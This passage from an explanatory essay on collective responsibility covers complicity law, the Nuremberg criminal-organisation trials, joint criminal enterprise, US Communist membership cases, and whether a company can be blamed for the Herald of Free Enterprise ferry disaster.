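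The first factor is shared intention. The more fully Dean, Kit and Rob act on a common plan, the more each person's conduct reflects the aims of the other two. The second is influence. If Kit talked Rob into coming, Kit can be blamed for Rob's part in the attack too. If Dean would have gone home had Kit asked him to, Kit's failure to ask also counts. The third is common knowledge of these intentions and influences. Collins and de Haan give the example of three siblings who want to protect their youngest sibling from a bully. Two of them tell the bully off, but the oldest beats him up, which the other two never expected and would not have supported. Collins and de Haan think Kutz holds those two responsible for too much.

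All three factors depend partly on luck. Kit does not control whether Rob is easily persuaded, or what Dean keeps in his jacket. Collins and de Haan accept that luck can affect what Kit is to blame for, but want his own choices to determine how much he is to blame. That is difficult, because the size of the harm also seems to matter. They imagine Willing Willy, who goes along with whatever his group does. Even if he is as blameworthy as anyone can be for helping to steal a wallet, he would be more blameworthy for contributing to genocide.

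Collins and de Haan propose that the group's harm sets a range of blame, and the person's own choices decide where in that range he falls. With figures they admit are invented, they suggest 1 to 20 for stealing a wallet and 2,000 to 3,000 for a genocide. This makes blame depend partly on luck again. Suppose Dean shoves Liam, who either gets up unhurt or hits his head on the kerb and dies. If the death raises the bottom of the range far enough, Kit is more to blame, although his choices and knowledge were the same in both cases. Collins and de Haan can reply that the two ranges may overlap, so Kit's degree of blame need not change. But Willy's case doesn't require ranges. He is more to blame in the genocide because he knew, or should have known, what he was helping to do.

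### Two degrees of murder

English law is much better at distinguishing whether an accessory shares responsibility for a murder than how much responsibility he bears. If he shares it, the court convicts him of the same offence as the killer and must give him the same life sentence, though the judge can set a shorter minimum term.

In June 2026 the Law Commission provisionally proposed dividing murder into two offences. Killing with intent to kill would be first-degree murder and would keep the compulsory life sentence. Killing with intent to cause serious injury would be second-degree murder, for which a life sentence would be optional. If Dean meant to kill Liam but Kit helped him intending only to break Liam's legs, the court could convict Dean of first-degree murder and Kit of second-degree murder.

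The Commission did not propose changing the rules on complicity, because they apply to every crime, not only homicide, but it acknowledged a strong case for reviewing them. It mentions a suggestion that an accessory should have to make a "significant contribution" to the crime. This would protect the boy who merely stood there, and it partly meets the objection that Kutz ignores whether people make a difference. Courts would still have to decide what counts as significant when ten people surround a victim and the outcome would have been the same if any one of them had stayed at home.

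The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *New report calls for reform of joint enterprise laws* (2026) urges a more sweeping change, in which people would answer only for their own actions. Taken literally, that goes too far, since the woman who hired a killer harmed the victim only through him. It makes more sense as a demand that courts look closely at what each defendant did.

The consultation on homicide offences closed on 30 September 2026. According to the Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026), a second paper, on defences and sentencing, is due in summer 2027 and the final report in 2028. The government will then decide whether to act on it. It rejected the Commission's 2006 proposals for reforming murder.

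## The criminal organisations at Nuremberg: membership as an offence

In 1945 the Allies had far too many suspects in Germany to prove what each one had done and intended, as English prosecutors must. The SS, the Nazi force that ran the concentration camps, had about 580,000 men in its fighting branch alone, and many of the people who could have identified its killers were dead. Murray Bernays, a lawyer in the US War Department, had suggested in 1944 that one court decide whether an organisation was criminal, so that other courts could then try people for belonging to it.

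The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union wrote this plan into the 1945 Charter of the International Military Tribunal, which tried leading Nazis at Nuremberg. While trying a member of an organisation, the judges could declare the organisation criminal. Courts elsewhere could then try its other members, who were not allowed to dispute that it was criminal. An Allied law of December 1945 set penalties for membership ranging from a fine to death.

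The Allies were already arresting people by rank. A 1945 report published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian lists groups for automatic arrest, including all SS officers and everyone who had held office in the Nazi Party, down to a low level. Convicting people of a crime requires blaming them, whereas detaining them temporarily as a precaution does not. The Nuremberg judges warned that the new procedure could cause great injustice if courts used it carelessly, and wrote that "criminal guilt is personal, and that mass punishments should be avoided".

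### One test for the group, another for its members

In its 1946 judgment, the International Military Tribunal compared a criminal organisation to a conspiracy, because both depend on people cooperating for criminal purposes. The organisation had to be a group "bound together and organized for a common purpose". It also had to have been formed or used in connection with crimes listed in the Charter, such as war crimes and crimes against humanity.

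Members were guilty only if they had joined or stayed knowing that the organisation was being used for such crimes, or had taken part in the crimes themselves. Those whom the state had drafted without giving them a choice were guilty only if they had personally committed them.

The judges built these limits into the declarations. In the case of the SS, they declared criminal only the group of members who met the conditions, not the whole organisation. Inferring that each member is guilty because the organisation is guilty would normally be a fallacy of division. Here the inference was safe because the judges had defined the group to contain only people who were individually at fault. But this definition also made the shortcut less useful, since a later court still had to find out what each defendant knew and whether he had had a choice. The declaration only saved the court from having to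 prove again what the SS had done.

One objection to the whole plan is that belonging to the SS was legal when these people joined. This is a serious objection to punishing them, but it matters less for blame, since a man who stayed in the SS knowing that it murdered prisoners did not need a law to know that he should leave.

### The three bodies declared criminal

The prosecution accused six bodies, counting the Gestapo (the secret political police) and the SD (an intelligence service that grew out of the SS) as one. The judges declared three of the six criminal, but left some people out of each declaration.

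| Body | Whom the declaration covered | Whom it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership Corps of the Nazi Party | National, regional, county and local leaders, and heads of office on the staffs of the top three levels | Leaders of blocks and cells, the smallest party units, and junior staff |
| Gestapo and SD | Officials, frontier police, and SD members and agents | Gestapo typists and cleaners, customs guards transferred to it in 1944, and the SD's honorary informers from outside the SS |
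| SS | Everyone it had officially accepted, including camp guards and soldiers | Its riding units, and conscripts who had no choice and committed no crimes |

All three declarations also left out people who had given up their positions or membership before the war began on 1 September 1939.

The judges had to decide what hundreds of thousands of people had known. They acknowledged that the SS had tried to keep some of its work secret, but thought that killing on such a scale must have been widely known. They also could not find any part of the SS that had stayed out of the crimes. This was good evidence about SS members in general, but the judges left it to a later court to decide whether a particular supply clerk in Norway had known.

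Many civil servants had moved to the security police, which included the Gestapo, when the government transferred them. They said that refusing would have meant resigning and perhaps falling out of favour. The International Military Tribunal still counted them as volunteers, because they risked only their position. That seems right for people who knew what the Gestapo did. Losing a job is a real hardship, but avoiding it doesn't excuse helping to send people to concentration camps.

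### The three bodies not declared criminal

The SA, the Nazi Party's brown-shirted street fighters, had beaten up opponents and guarded early concentration camps. The judges described it as made up largely of "ruffians and bullies" until Hitler had its leaders killed in 1934. But nobody had shown that its early crimes were part of a plan for aggressive war, so the Charter did not cover them. After 1934 the SA mattered much less. Some units blew up synagogues in 1938 or mistreated Jews in the ghettos of Vilna and Kaunas, but the judges could not say that members generally took part in these crimes or even knew about them.

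The judges' point about the early years concerns only their powers, so it does not affect who is to blame. A man who joined the SA in 1933 to beat up socialists is to blame for the beatings he gave. The finding about later members is a better defence because it concerns what they knew and did.

The judges gave two reasons for not declaring the Reich Cabinet criminal. First, it had not met since 1937, and Hitler had revealed his war plans to a small circle instead, so there was no evidence that the Cabinet had acted as a group in these crimes. Second, it was small. Of its 48 members, eight were dead and 17 were already on trial, which left at most 23 for whom a declaration could matter, and courts could easily try them individually. This second reason shows that declarations were meant to cope with large numbers of people, not to single out the worst offenders.

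The tribunal also refused to declare the General Staff and High Command criminal. The prosecution had listed the roughly 130 officers who held certain top military posts between February 1938 and May 1945 and called them a group. It had not accused the army itself, which is certainly an organisation.

The judges replied that these officers had planned and conferred much as commanders do in other countries. They reasoned that if this made the officers a group in the required sense, the top commanders of every nation would also be a group, rather than "an aggregation of military men". This argument is weak by itself, since it might only show that every country has such a group and most of these groups are innocent.

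The judges had a better argument for not declaring the General Staff and High Command criminal. The International Military Tribunal held that a German general could not have known he was joining this organisation, because it existed only in the indictment. He knew only that he had reached a high rank, whereas a man who entered the SS knew he was joining something, whether or not he wanted to. A court could convict generals who had planned an invasion together for that plan. But the indictment's list also included men who had held their posts at different times and in different services, and being on the same list was no reason to treat them all as partners. The Soviet judge, Iona Nikitchenko, disagreed and would have declared both this body and the Cabinet criminal.

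Despite the refusal, the judges called the generals "a ruthless military caste", found the evidence against many of them convincing, and urged that the guilty stand trial. They sentenced three of the generals, Hermann Göring, Wilhelm Keitel and Alfred Jodl, to death. In 1948 an American court convicted another eleven senior officers.

### What happened to the members

American judges held twelve further trials at Nuremberg. Heller (2011), in *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the origins of International Criminal Law*, reports that prosecutors charged 87 of the defendants with membership, always together with other crimes. The courts convicted 74 defendants of membership, but acquitted ten of these on every other charge.

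The prosecutors wanted to convict anyone who should have known about an organisation's crimes, and to make defendants prove their ignorance. The judges instead required proof of actual knowledge, but they were willing to infer it from a person's position. They convicted Josef Altstötter, a senior official in the Justice Ministry, partly because they thought nobody so intelligent and so high in the SS could have been unaware of what it did. They also considered whether someone was a member in more than name. Heinrich Bütefisch, a manager at the chemical company IG Farben, held an honorary SS rank, but the court acquitted him of membership because he had not taken the oath, refused to wear the uniform and never attended SS functions.

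Most people tried only for membership were in the British zone of occupation. The Bundesarchiv's *Spruchgericht Bielefeld* describes special German courts, one for each of six internment camps, in which a qualified judge sat with two lay people, none of whom could be a former Nazi Party member. Hansard (1947), the British parliamentary record, reports that 18,900 people were awaiting trial in May 1947. By the end of 1948 the courts had tried more than 20,000 people and convicted 75 per cent, the Foreign Secretary reported in Hansard (1949). The fact that a quarter were not convicted suggests that the courts considered more than whether a defendant's name was on a membership list.

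The sentences could be short. Polizei Bielefeld's *Entnazifizierung* (2021) describes Georg Schenkemeyer, a police officer who had temporarily led an SS regiment. A court gave him three months in prison in 1947, after he had spent about two years in internment. British military tribunals were much harsher towards people charged with specific war crimes. Hansard's *Germany War Crime Trials* records that they sentenced 230 of 937 defendants to death and acquitted 260.

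Far more people went through denazification, a separate procedure that could lead to fines, bans from certain jobs or, in the worst cases, years in a labour camp. Nearly 13.5 million people registered in the American zone, according to *The Present Status of Denazification* (German History in Documents and Images, 1950). Officials sorted them into five categories: major offenders, offenders, lesser offenders, followers and exonerated.

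The law applied to about 3.6 million of these people. German History in Documents and Images' *Aufgliederung der Entnazifizierungseinstufungen in den westlichen Besatzungszonen* records that tribunals dealt with 950,126 cases and prosecutors dropped the rest without a charge, including 2,504,686 under amnesties. It also reports that 2.5 per cent of the people whom the tribunals examined closely were major offenders or offenders, which is about 24,000 people.

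These figures are a poor measure of how many people were to blame. The zones used different procedures, and the Americans amnestied many people because they were young or poor. Even with forms and categories in place of trials, there were too many cases to judge each one carefully. Whether Germans who had joined no organisation bore any responsibility is a separate question.

### From membership to joint criminal enterprise

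In 1993 the United Nations set up a tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, advised against making membership an offence, and the tribunal's statute left it out. But the tribunal's judges still had to deal with crimes that many people had committed together.

The later American trials at Nuremberg offered a model, in which judges convicted people of being "connected with plans or enterprises" that led to crimes. The prosecution had to show that a criminal enterprise existed, that somebody committed a crime in pursuit of it, and that the defendant knew of the enterprise and took part. One court explained that deporting and murdering the Jews of Europe was too large a task for one man. Some people launched the programme, while others worked out the details, found staff, issued orders, carried out the killings or distributed the stolen property.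 Heller thinks these rulings anticipated the modern doctrine of joint criminal enterprise.

The Yugoslav tribunal set out that doctrine in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who had joined in attacks on non-Serb villages. Five men had been shot dead in one of them, Jaskići, but nobody could show that Tadić had fired. The appeal judges convicted him anyway, because he had joined a plan to drive non-Serbs out of the region by force, knowing that somebody might be killed. They described three forms of joint criminal enterprise:

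1. People share an intention to commit a crime, and one of them commits it.
2. People knowingly help to run a system of ill-treatment, such as a concentration camp, and intend to further it.
3. People share a criminal plan, and one of them commits a further crime that was a foreseeable result. The others are guilty of it too if they knew of the risk and willingly took it.

This doctrine is fairer than the Nuremberg offence of membership in that it requires a defendant to have contributed something. But critics joked that JCE stood for "just convict everyone". In 2005 the American legal scholars Allison Danner and Jenny Martinez warned that it could turn into guilt by association if prosecutors defined the enterprise broadly enough. A plan to rule a region by force might include a president, a mayor and a man at a roadblock who have never heard of one another. In 2007 the appeal judges extended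 the doctrine, holding that the people who carried out the killings need not belong to the enterprise, as long as one of its members used them to further the plan.

The third form has attracted the most criticism. It lets a court convict someone of a murder he foresaw but did not intend, a rule the British Supreme Court abandoned in Ameen Jogee's case. In 2010 a court trying Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia refused to apply this form because it had not been part of international law in the 1970s. But the judges dealing with the last Yugoslav cases kept it. They declined to follow the British ruling in 2019, when Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, relied on it in his appeal.

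Defenders can fairly say that leaders seldom fire a gun, and that a law that punished only the shooter would miss those most responsible. This argument supports the first form, since leaders who order the removal of a population usually intend the violence, but it gives little support to convicting a villager of murder because he foresaw what someone else might do. Heller thinks the Nuremberg courts were better than the modern doctrine in at least one respect, because they distinguished more finely between degrees of fault.

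### Communist Party members in the United States

American courts faced a similar question about membership during the Cold War. Oklahoma required its employees to swear that they had not, in the previous five years, belonged to any organisation on the US Attorney General's list of subversive groups. Several staff at a state college refused to take the oath and lost their jobs. In *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952), the US Supreme Court struck the oath down because it treated people who had known what they were joining the same as people who had not.

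"But membership may be innocent," Justice Tom Clark wrote. Someone may join a group without knowing what it does. A harmless group may fall under the control of extremists after she joins, or a group may have got rid of its extremists before she arrives. The case concerned jobs, not prison, but Clark thought that dismissal for disloyalty badly damaged a person's reputation and marked her as blameworthy in the eyes of the community.

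The Smith Act of 1940 made it a crime to belong to a group while knowing that it called for the violent overthrow of the government. Junius Scales, a Communist Party organiser in North Carolina, could not claim ignorance of that aim, and a court sentenced him to six years in prison. His lawyer before the U.S. Supreme Court was Telford Taylor, who had led the prosecution in the twelve American trials at Nuremberg.

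Scales lost by five votes to four when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Scales v. United States* in 1961. Justice John Harlan accepted that guilt is personal, and that a person who merely joins a group may only be expressing approval. But he read the law as applying only to active members who knew of the party's illegal aim and specifically intended to bring about a violent revolution as soon as possible. He compared such a member to an accomplice, reasoning that when an organisation assigns a crime to one person, another who works in its ranks to help the crime succeed is no more entitled to escape punishment.

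The Nuremberg tribunal had required knowledge but not this kind of intention. Harlan had good reason to ask for more, since a political party can have both lawful and unlawful aims. A Communist might have joined to fight for higher wages or against segregation, and put up with the talk of revolution. Harlan wrote that such a person "may be foolish, deluded, or perhaps merely optimistic", but was not a criminal. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the government could not punish people who knew about a group's illegal aims but did not share them.

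Justice William Douglas, who dissented in Scales's case, thought the majority had still legalised guilt by association, because Scales had committed no illegal act besides belonging. That isn't quite fair to Harlan's test, which requires activity and intention. But Douglas had a point about the crime itself, because Scales's membership connected him with speeches and classes about a revolution that nobody had begun, rather than with mass murder, as membership did at Nuremberg. President Kennedy commuted Scales's sentence after 15 months, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Scales v. United States*.

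### A clerk, a conscript and a donor

These rulings suggest four conditions for blaming someone for belonging to an organisation. The organisation must have a criminal purpose, or people must be using it for one. The member must know this, and must have had a real choice about joining or staying. The member must also do something that supports the crimes, though how much they must do depends on the organisation. Even turning up every day helps a unit that exists to kill civilians, while paying a subscription to a party with many lawful aims is little evidence that someone supports its unlawful ones.

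Suppose Greta types deportation lists for the Gestapo. She can read what she types, she could look for another job, and her lists help officers find their victims. She meets all four conditions, yet the Nuremberg judges left clerks out of the declaration, as the prosecution had suggested. That was a sensible way to keep thousands of typists and cleaners out of court, but it doesn't show that Greta was blameless. In 2022 a German court convicted Irmgard Furchner of helping to murder more than 10,500 people, though not of belonging to any organisation. She had been secretary to the commandant of the Stutthof concentration camp, and was 18 when she started.

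Greta is still less to blame than the officer who chose the names. The American courts drew a similar distinction between two auditors who had worked for the SS office that ran the camps. They acquitted Josef Vogt, who had only checked accounts, and convicted Hans Hohberg, who had also advised the SS on its businesses and helped direct their finances.

Suppose the army drafts Karl into the Waffen-SS, the fighting branch of the SS, in 1944. About a third of all who joined it were conscripts. Karl may know what the SS does, but he had no choice about joining, so nobody should blame him for being a member. If he shoots prisoners, he is to blame for that unless he was forced to. One Nuremberg court accordingly convicted Waldemar von Radetzky of membership, although he had been drafted, because he had taken part in executions. Another acquitted Leo Volk only because he was a conscript, despite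 finding that he had helped to run the concentration camps. Heller rightly calls that acquittal a mistake.

A court made the opposite mistake with Matthias Graf, a member of the SD. There was evidence that he had been under compulsion, but the court thought it could not acquit him, because the 1946 judgment had described the SD as a voluntary organisation, so it only gave him a lighter sentence. The court let a statement about SD members in general outweigh the evidence about Graf himself, which was the kind of injustice the 1946 judges had feared. By contrast, Richard Darré, a former agriculture minister, was acquitted of membership in the SS. He had joined freely, but Himmler and Hitler had refused to let him resign.

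The industrialist Friedrich Flick never joined the SS, but for years he gave its leader, Heinrich Himmler, about 100,000 marks annually. An American court convicted him of supporting a criminal organisation. The judges accepted that he might at first have thought he was funding Himmler's cultural hobbies, but he kept paying after the crimes of the SS became widely known. By then he was doing more for the SS than many of its members, and he could have stopped, though perhaps at some risk.

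Karl Rasche, the head of the Dresdner Bank, lent money to SS businesses that he knew were using slaves. The judges decided that this did not make him a participant in the slave-labour programme, because a bank sells credit as a shop sells goods. Heller calls this leniency unprincipled, which seems right, because Rasche knew what he was funding and a loan can pay for a camp factory just as a gift can.

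The same conditions protect other donors, such as an American who gave five dollars to a Communist strike fund in 1935. She may have known that the party talked about revolution, but she was paying for strikers' food.

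## The Herald of Free Enterprise: a company as the one to blame

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the British car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck as the ship gathered speed, and it capsized just outside the harbour. The disaster killed 193 people, according to the British government's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*.

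Mark Stanley, the assistant bosun, should have closed the doors, but he was asleep in his cabin. The bosun had been working near them and left them open because he didn't think closing them was his job. The chief officer, Leslie Sabel, had to make sure they were shut, but the company's orders also required him to be on the bridge before departure. He went up believing he had seen Stanley on his way to close them. The captain, David Lewry, could not see the doors from the bridge. He assumed they were shut unless somebody told him otherwise, and nobody did.

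### The request for warning lights

Mr Justice Sheen, who led the public inquiry, blamed Stanley, Sabel and Lewry for the immediate failure and suspended the two officers' certificates. But he thought the underlying faults lay higher up in the company, then called Townsend Car Ferries.

The company's ships had put to sea with open doors at least five times before. In 1983, on one of those occasions, the assistant bosun of a sister ship had fallen asleep, as Stanley did. In 1985 a captain asked for lights on the bridge that would show whether the doors were shut. Managers on shore passed the request around and made fun of it, and one wrote, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" Within days of the disaster, the company fitted such lights to its other ships.

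The company had also urged its officers to leave Zeebrugge early, and its directors had never properly considered what safety orders the ships needed. Sheen concluded that everyone in management, from the board to the junior superintendents, shared responsibility, and that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected the company from top to bottom.

### Why the trial collapsed

An inquest jury decided that the victims had been unlawfully killed. In 1989 prosecutors charged seven individuals and the company, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), with manslaughter. The trial ended in October 1990, after 27 days. The judge, Sir Michael Turner, told the jury to acquit the company, Lewry and four former senior officials or officers, and prosecutors then dropped the charges against Sabel and Stanley.

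The law then required the prosecution to prove that a defendant had run an "obvious" and serious risk. Several of the company's captains said it had never occurred to them that a ship might sail with its doors open. Witnesses from other shipping lines described taking different precautions, but did not say that the Herald's system was obviously dangerous. "It was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them," Turner said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. Lewry's lawyer said the same procedures had proved safe on 60,000 crossings. This reasoning works against the victims, because the more thoroughly a company neglects a danger, the fewer of its staff will have noticed it.

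The identification doctrine was a further obstacle to the case against the company. A company has no mind or hands of its own, so English judges looked for a person senior enough to count as its "directing mind". The company was guilty of manslaughter only if that person was. Turner refused to combine the smaller faults of several people into one serious enough for manslaughter, and without a guilty senior individual he had to end the case against the company too.

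In September 1997 an express train passed two warning signals at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. Two safety systems that could have prevented the crash were switched off, and the driver had no second competent person with him. The train company admitted a health and safety offence, and the judge fined it £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management". But in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the Court of Appeal confirmed that a company could not be guilty of manslaughter at common law unless an identified individual was also guilty of it. The court also refused to let different people's faults be added together to convict the company.

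One argument against adding up the failures was that evidence against one defendant cannot strengthen the case against another. That rule rightly protects individuals, but it is less persuasive when the defendant is the company, because the officer's conflicting orders, the missing lights and the pressure to leave early were parts of one system that the company ran.

The doctrine was also much harder on small firms than on large ones. The first company convicted of manslaughter in England, in 1994, ran an activity centre that had sent teenagers out to sea in canoes, and four of them had died. Its managing director controlled the whole business, so his conviction automatically made the company guilty too. Relatives of the Herald's victims complained that a board could protect a larger company by making no director responsible for safety.

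### Was anyone's share of the blame missing?

A responsibility gap arises when the individuals involved in a serious harm deserve less blame, in total, than the harm seems to warrant. List (2019) illustrates this in *Group Responsibility* with the Herald, an example borrowed from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit. Almost 200 people died because of the way a company ran its ships, and no court convicted anybody.

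The acquittals show a gap in convictions, which is not the same as a gap in blame. Sheen criticised many people by name or by rank. A captain had warned the managers who laughed at the proposed lights, and the directors had neglected an obvious part of their job. The wrongs these people committed may account for most of the blame. For a clear example of a gap in blame, we have to imagine, as List does for the sake of argument, that no individual at the company did anything wrong.

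Even then, it wouldn't follow that the company was to blame. List warns against arguing that groups must be responsible because blaming only individuals leaves undesirable gaps in responsibility. Perhaps nobody is to blame for some harms. List imagines a crush in a town centre, caused by an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians, in which people get hurt although neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong. Nobody would blame the pedestrians as a group just to have someone to resent.

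The philosopher Hein Duijf suggested to List that a gap is better seen as a sign that part of our view of responsibility needs revising. We might decide that there was no gap after all, because nobody is responsible for a freak accident. We might expect more of individuals, for example by blaming a manager for a danger he never bothered to think about. Or we might hold the group responsible. The last option requires a reason to think that the group is the kind of thing that can be to blame.

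### What a company needs to be an agent

List, drawing on a book he wrote with Pettit, counts anything as an agent if it meets three conditions:

1. Representation. It has states that encode how things are, as beliefs do.
2. Motivation. It has states that encode how it would like things to be, as goals do.
3. Action. It responds to information and acts in pursuit of its goals in line with its beliefs.

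The ferry company had timetables, accounts and reports from its captains. It aimed to carry more cars and lorries at a profit, and it changed its sailings when traffic changed. But having information, a goal and the ability to act on them is easy. List accepts that a thermostat meets these conditions in a very simple way, because it registers the temperature, has a target, and switches the heating on or off. People don't resent thermostats, so meeting these conditions isn't enough to make it reasonable to blame a company.

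An agent must meet three further conditions to be fit to be held responsible. It must be a moral agent, able to judge whether its options are right or wrong and to be guided by those judgments. It must have, or have reasonable access to, the information it needs to make them. And it must have enough freedom and control to choose between its options.

Most companies can plausibly meet these conditions. A board can adopt a rule against endangering passengers, appoint someone to enforce it and cancel a sailing that would break it. The ferry company had the information from its captains, and it fitted the lights quickly after the disaster, which shows that it could have fitted them before. A company that had no way to take safety into account would be a harder case. List suggests that society could require powerful organisations to show that they meet the conditions before they receive a licence,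 and a ferry company that could not show this should never have been allowed to carry passengers.

Two friends who share a plan to carry a sofa downstairs do not form an additional agent of this kind. We may need to posit one, though, when a committee has to make a decision.

### Three managers vote on the lights

Suppose a ferry company leaves safety spending to a committee of three managers, Anna, Bashir and Clare. They agree to buy warning lights if, and only if, there is a serious danger of a ferry sailing with its doors open, the lights would reduce that danger, and the company can afford them.

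| | Serious danger? | Would lights help? | Affordable? | Buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bashir | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clare | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager's view is consistent, but the committee's view is inconsistent if it adopts the majority's answer to every question. It accepts all the reasons that it said would together be enough to buy the lights, and then refuses to buy them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List illustrates it with a court of three judges, a case that the American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager made famous in 1986.

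The committee could vote on the three questions and base the purchase on the answers, but it would then buy lights that none of its members wanted. It could instead vote only on the purchase and refuse, but to be consistent it would then have to deny at least one thing that most of its members believe. Changing the voting rule would not solve this problem in general. List cites mathematical results showing that no democratically organised group can always follow the majority on each of several connected issues and remain consistent. A group that wants a consistent view must sometimes adopt one that most of its members do not hold.

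Suppose the committee votes only on whether to buy the lights and decides against it, and a ferry then sinks with its doors open. Anna can say she thought there was no money, Bashir that he had read a study that found such lights unreliable, and Clare that the captains had told her the doors were always shut. If these were all reasonable mistakes, none of the three may deserve much blame. But the committee can't use any of these excuses, because most of its members rejected each one. It is hard to explain what went wrong without mentioning how the committee decided.

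The example shows that a committee's view on whether the lights are affordable can differ from the view of most of its members. It is not a complete case for blaming the group, because three managers who compare their answers should notice that something is wrong, and if they don't bother to compare them, they are themselves at fault. Nor does it show that the committee has a mind in any rich sense, since its decision still follows from three people's votes and a rule.

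### Is a company's mind a figure of speech?

That result matters for an objection by the British philosopher Anthony Quinton, who argued in 1975 that talk about what groups believe or want is "plainly metaphorical", an indirect way of talking about their members. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are. List agrees that this may be right about the working class, which has no way of making decisions. But Quinton's account doesn't work for the committee of three managers, which may decide to buy lights that every member would rather not buy.

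List also argues that the social sciences need to treat some groups as agents. Economists explain a firm's prices by what it expects and wants, and students of the Cold War likewise explained American and Soviet moves. If we can't explain what something does without treating it as an agent, we have some reason to believe that it is one. We can often predict that a company will raise its fares without knowing who its managers are, and the prediction may still hold after they have all left. This counts against the objection that the explanation is only a convenient summary of what many managers did.

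Other critics accept that companies act but deny that they can be to blame. Jan Narveson wrote that, apart from individuals, "nothing else can literally be the bearer of full responsibility." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the British philosopher R. S. Downie argued in 1969 that blame requires a faulty moral choice and that only individuals make moral choices. The American philosopher Kirk Ludwig developed the most detailed version of this approach. On his account, sentences about what a company does are really about the individuals who hold roles in it, some of whom have the authority to act in its name.

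One reply, from Peter French, is that only a group can disband or lose a football match. That is true, but it does not show that a group can be blamed, since nobody blames a river for bursting its banks. List's reply is better. A person's acts depend entirely on what goes on in her brain and muscles, but she is the one who acts, not her cerebellum. In the same way, a company can act even though its acts depend entirely on what people do. List adds that the person would still be the one who acts if an intelligent device took over her cerebellum's work.

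The comparison is limited because an employee, unlike a cerebellum, can refuse an order, so employees remain open to blame for what they do at work. But Narveson also has to show that, once we have blamed each employee fairly, there is nothing left to hold against the company. In the case of the three managers, there does seem to be something left, which is the way of deciding that led them to refuse the lights even though they had agreed on every reason to buy them.

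### Blaming something that feels nothing

In a 2017 paper, the philosopher Matthew Baddorf argued that groups are not suitable targets of blame, because anything with a mind must be conscious and groups are not. List agrees that groups are not conscious. According to some theories of the brain, consciousness requires fast and massive feedback like that in the human cortex, and no company's staff exchange information that way. But List doesn't include consciousness among the conditions for responsibility. He thinks it matters instead to whether we owe an agent anything for its own sake. A company may have a right to own ships because that is useful to people, but it has no interests that matter in themselves.

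Christopher Thompson argues more specifically that the lack of feeling matters because when we resent someone, we want him to feel guilty, and guilt involves caring about the person he has wronged. A company can record that it broke a rule, issue an apology and pay compensation, but it can't care about a drowned passenger. Thompson concludes that we can only manage companies, as we might manage a dangerous psychopath.

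Defenders reply that caring may consist partly in what an agent attends to and what it will give up. A company that buys safety equipment at the expense of its profits, even when nobody is watching, treats its passengers as if they matter. The philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess have argued that companies can have states that function as guilt does. This doesn't fully answer Thompson, because a widow may want somebody to be sorry, which only people can be, and not merely to behave as a sorry person would. But she may also want the company to admit that it valued an early departure above her husband's life and to change how it runs its ships. It makes sense to demand these things of a company because, unlike a natural disaster, it can do them.

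### Who was in control?

*A Pathology of Group Agency* (Rachar, 2024) raises a problem about control. A group acts only through its members, who are agents themselves and control their own bodies. If Stanley controlled whether he got up to close the doors, it is hard to see what was left for the company to control.

List and Pettit answer with the example of a flask of boiling water that cracks. One molecule hit the glass hard enough to break it, but the boiling is also a useful explanation, because if that molecule had missed, another would almost certainly have cracked the flask. List and Pettit say that the temperature "programmed for" the crack and the molecule's impact produced it. In the same way, a group can arrange things so that some member will bring about a result, whichever member it turns out to be.

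The Herald fits this account well. Stanley's nap explains why the doors were open on 6 March. But the company relied on one tired man, gave the officer who should have checked on him a reason to be elsewhere, and left the captain with no way of knowing whether the doors were shut. Sooner or later somebody else would have overslept, as somebody already had in 1983.

Programming for a result can't be enough for blame, since boiling water is not to blame for a broken flask. The result must also have something to do with the group's own judgment. This condition is easily met when a board orders the act, but nobody at the ferry company wanted a ship to sail with its doors open. Rachar's main example is similar. The leader of the Proud Boys, a far-right American organisation, disavowed a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in 2017, but some members went anyway, as they have to other such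 events. Rachar argues that a group may be responsible for a pattern of conduct it never endorsed if the way it is organised keeps producing that conduct and it fails to deal with the problem. The five earlier sailings with open doors were such a pattern, and the company had at least one cheap proposal for ending it.

### A company that cannot consider the harm

Some companies may be so badly designed that they fail List and Pettit's conditions. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, imagines a firm called ACME whose constitution forbids considering the environment or sacrificing any profit for it. ACME cuts down part of the Amazon rainforest, pollutes the groundwater and bribes officials. It could not have decided otherwise under its own rules, so on the standard account it lacked the necessary control and has an excuse. Piovarchy thinks most villagers with poisoned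 wells would find this a terrible excuse.

He proposes an attributionist account of blame, on which an agent is blameworthy when its conduct expresses an objectionable judgment about what counts as a reason, whether or not it could have judged differently. A company that can't help a flooded village because it has no boats doesn't show a lack of regard for the villagers, but ACME does, because its conduct expresses the judgment that the villagers' illness is no reason to stop. The account also partly answers Thompson, since a company that is unable to care about people may still treat their suffering as irrelevant.

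One alternative is to trace the blame back to ACME's founders, who wrote its constitution and probably do deserve blame. Piovarchy objects to tracing in general because it picks the wrong target. The villagers resent the poisoning, not what the founders wrote years earlier, perhaps without ever having heard of the river.

Many philosophers will still think it unfair to blame any agent for what it could not avoid. This objection is serious when we blame a person, who suffers from undeserved blame, but weaker when we blame a company, if List is right that companies have no feelings to hurt and no interests that matter in themselves. The remaining danger is that the blame will spread to ACME's employees, who may have had no say in its constitution.

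It can also be hard to tell whose judgment an act expresses. One manager's joking reply to a request for warning lights expressed his own judgment, but not necessarily the ferry company's. It is fair to attribute the judgment to the company if it was his job to answer such requests, others saw his answer, and nobody with the power to overrule him did so, which is roughly what happened in 1985.

### The 2007 law

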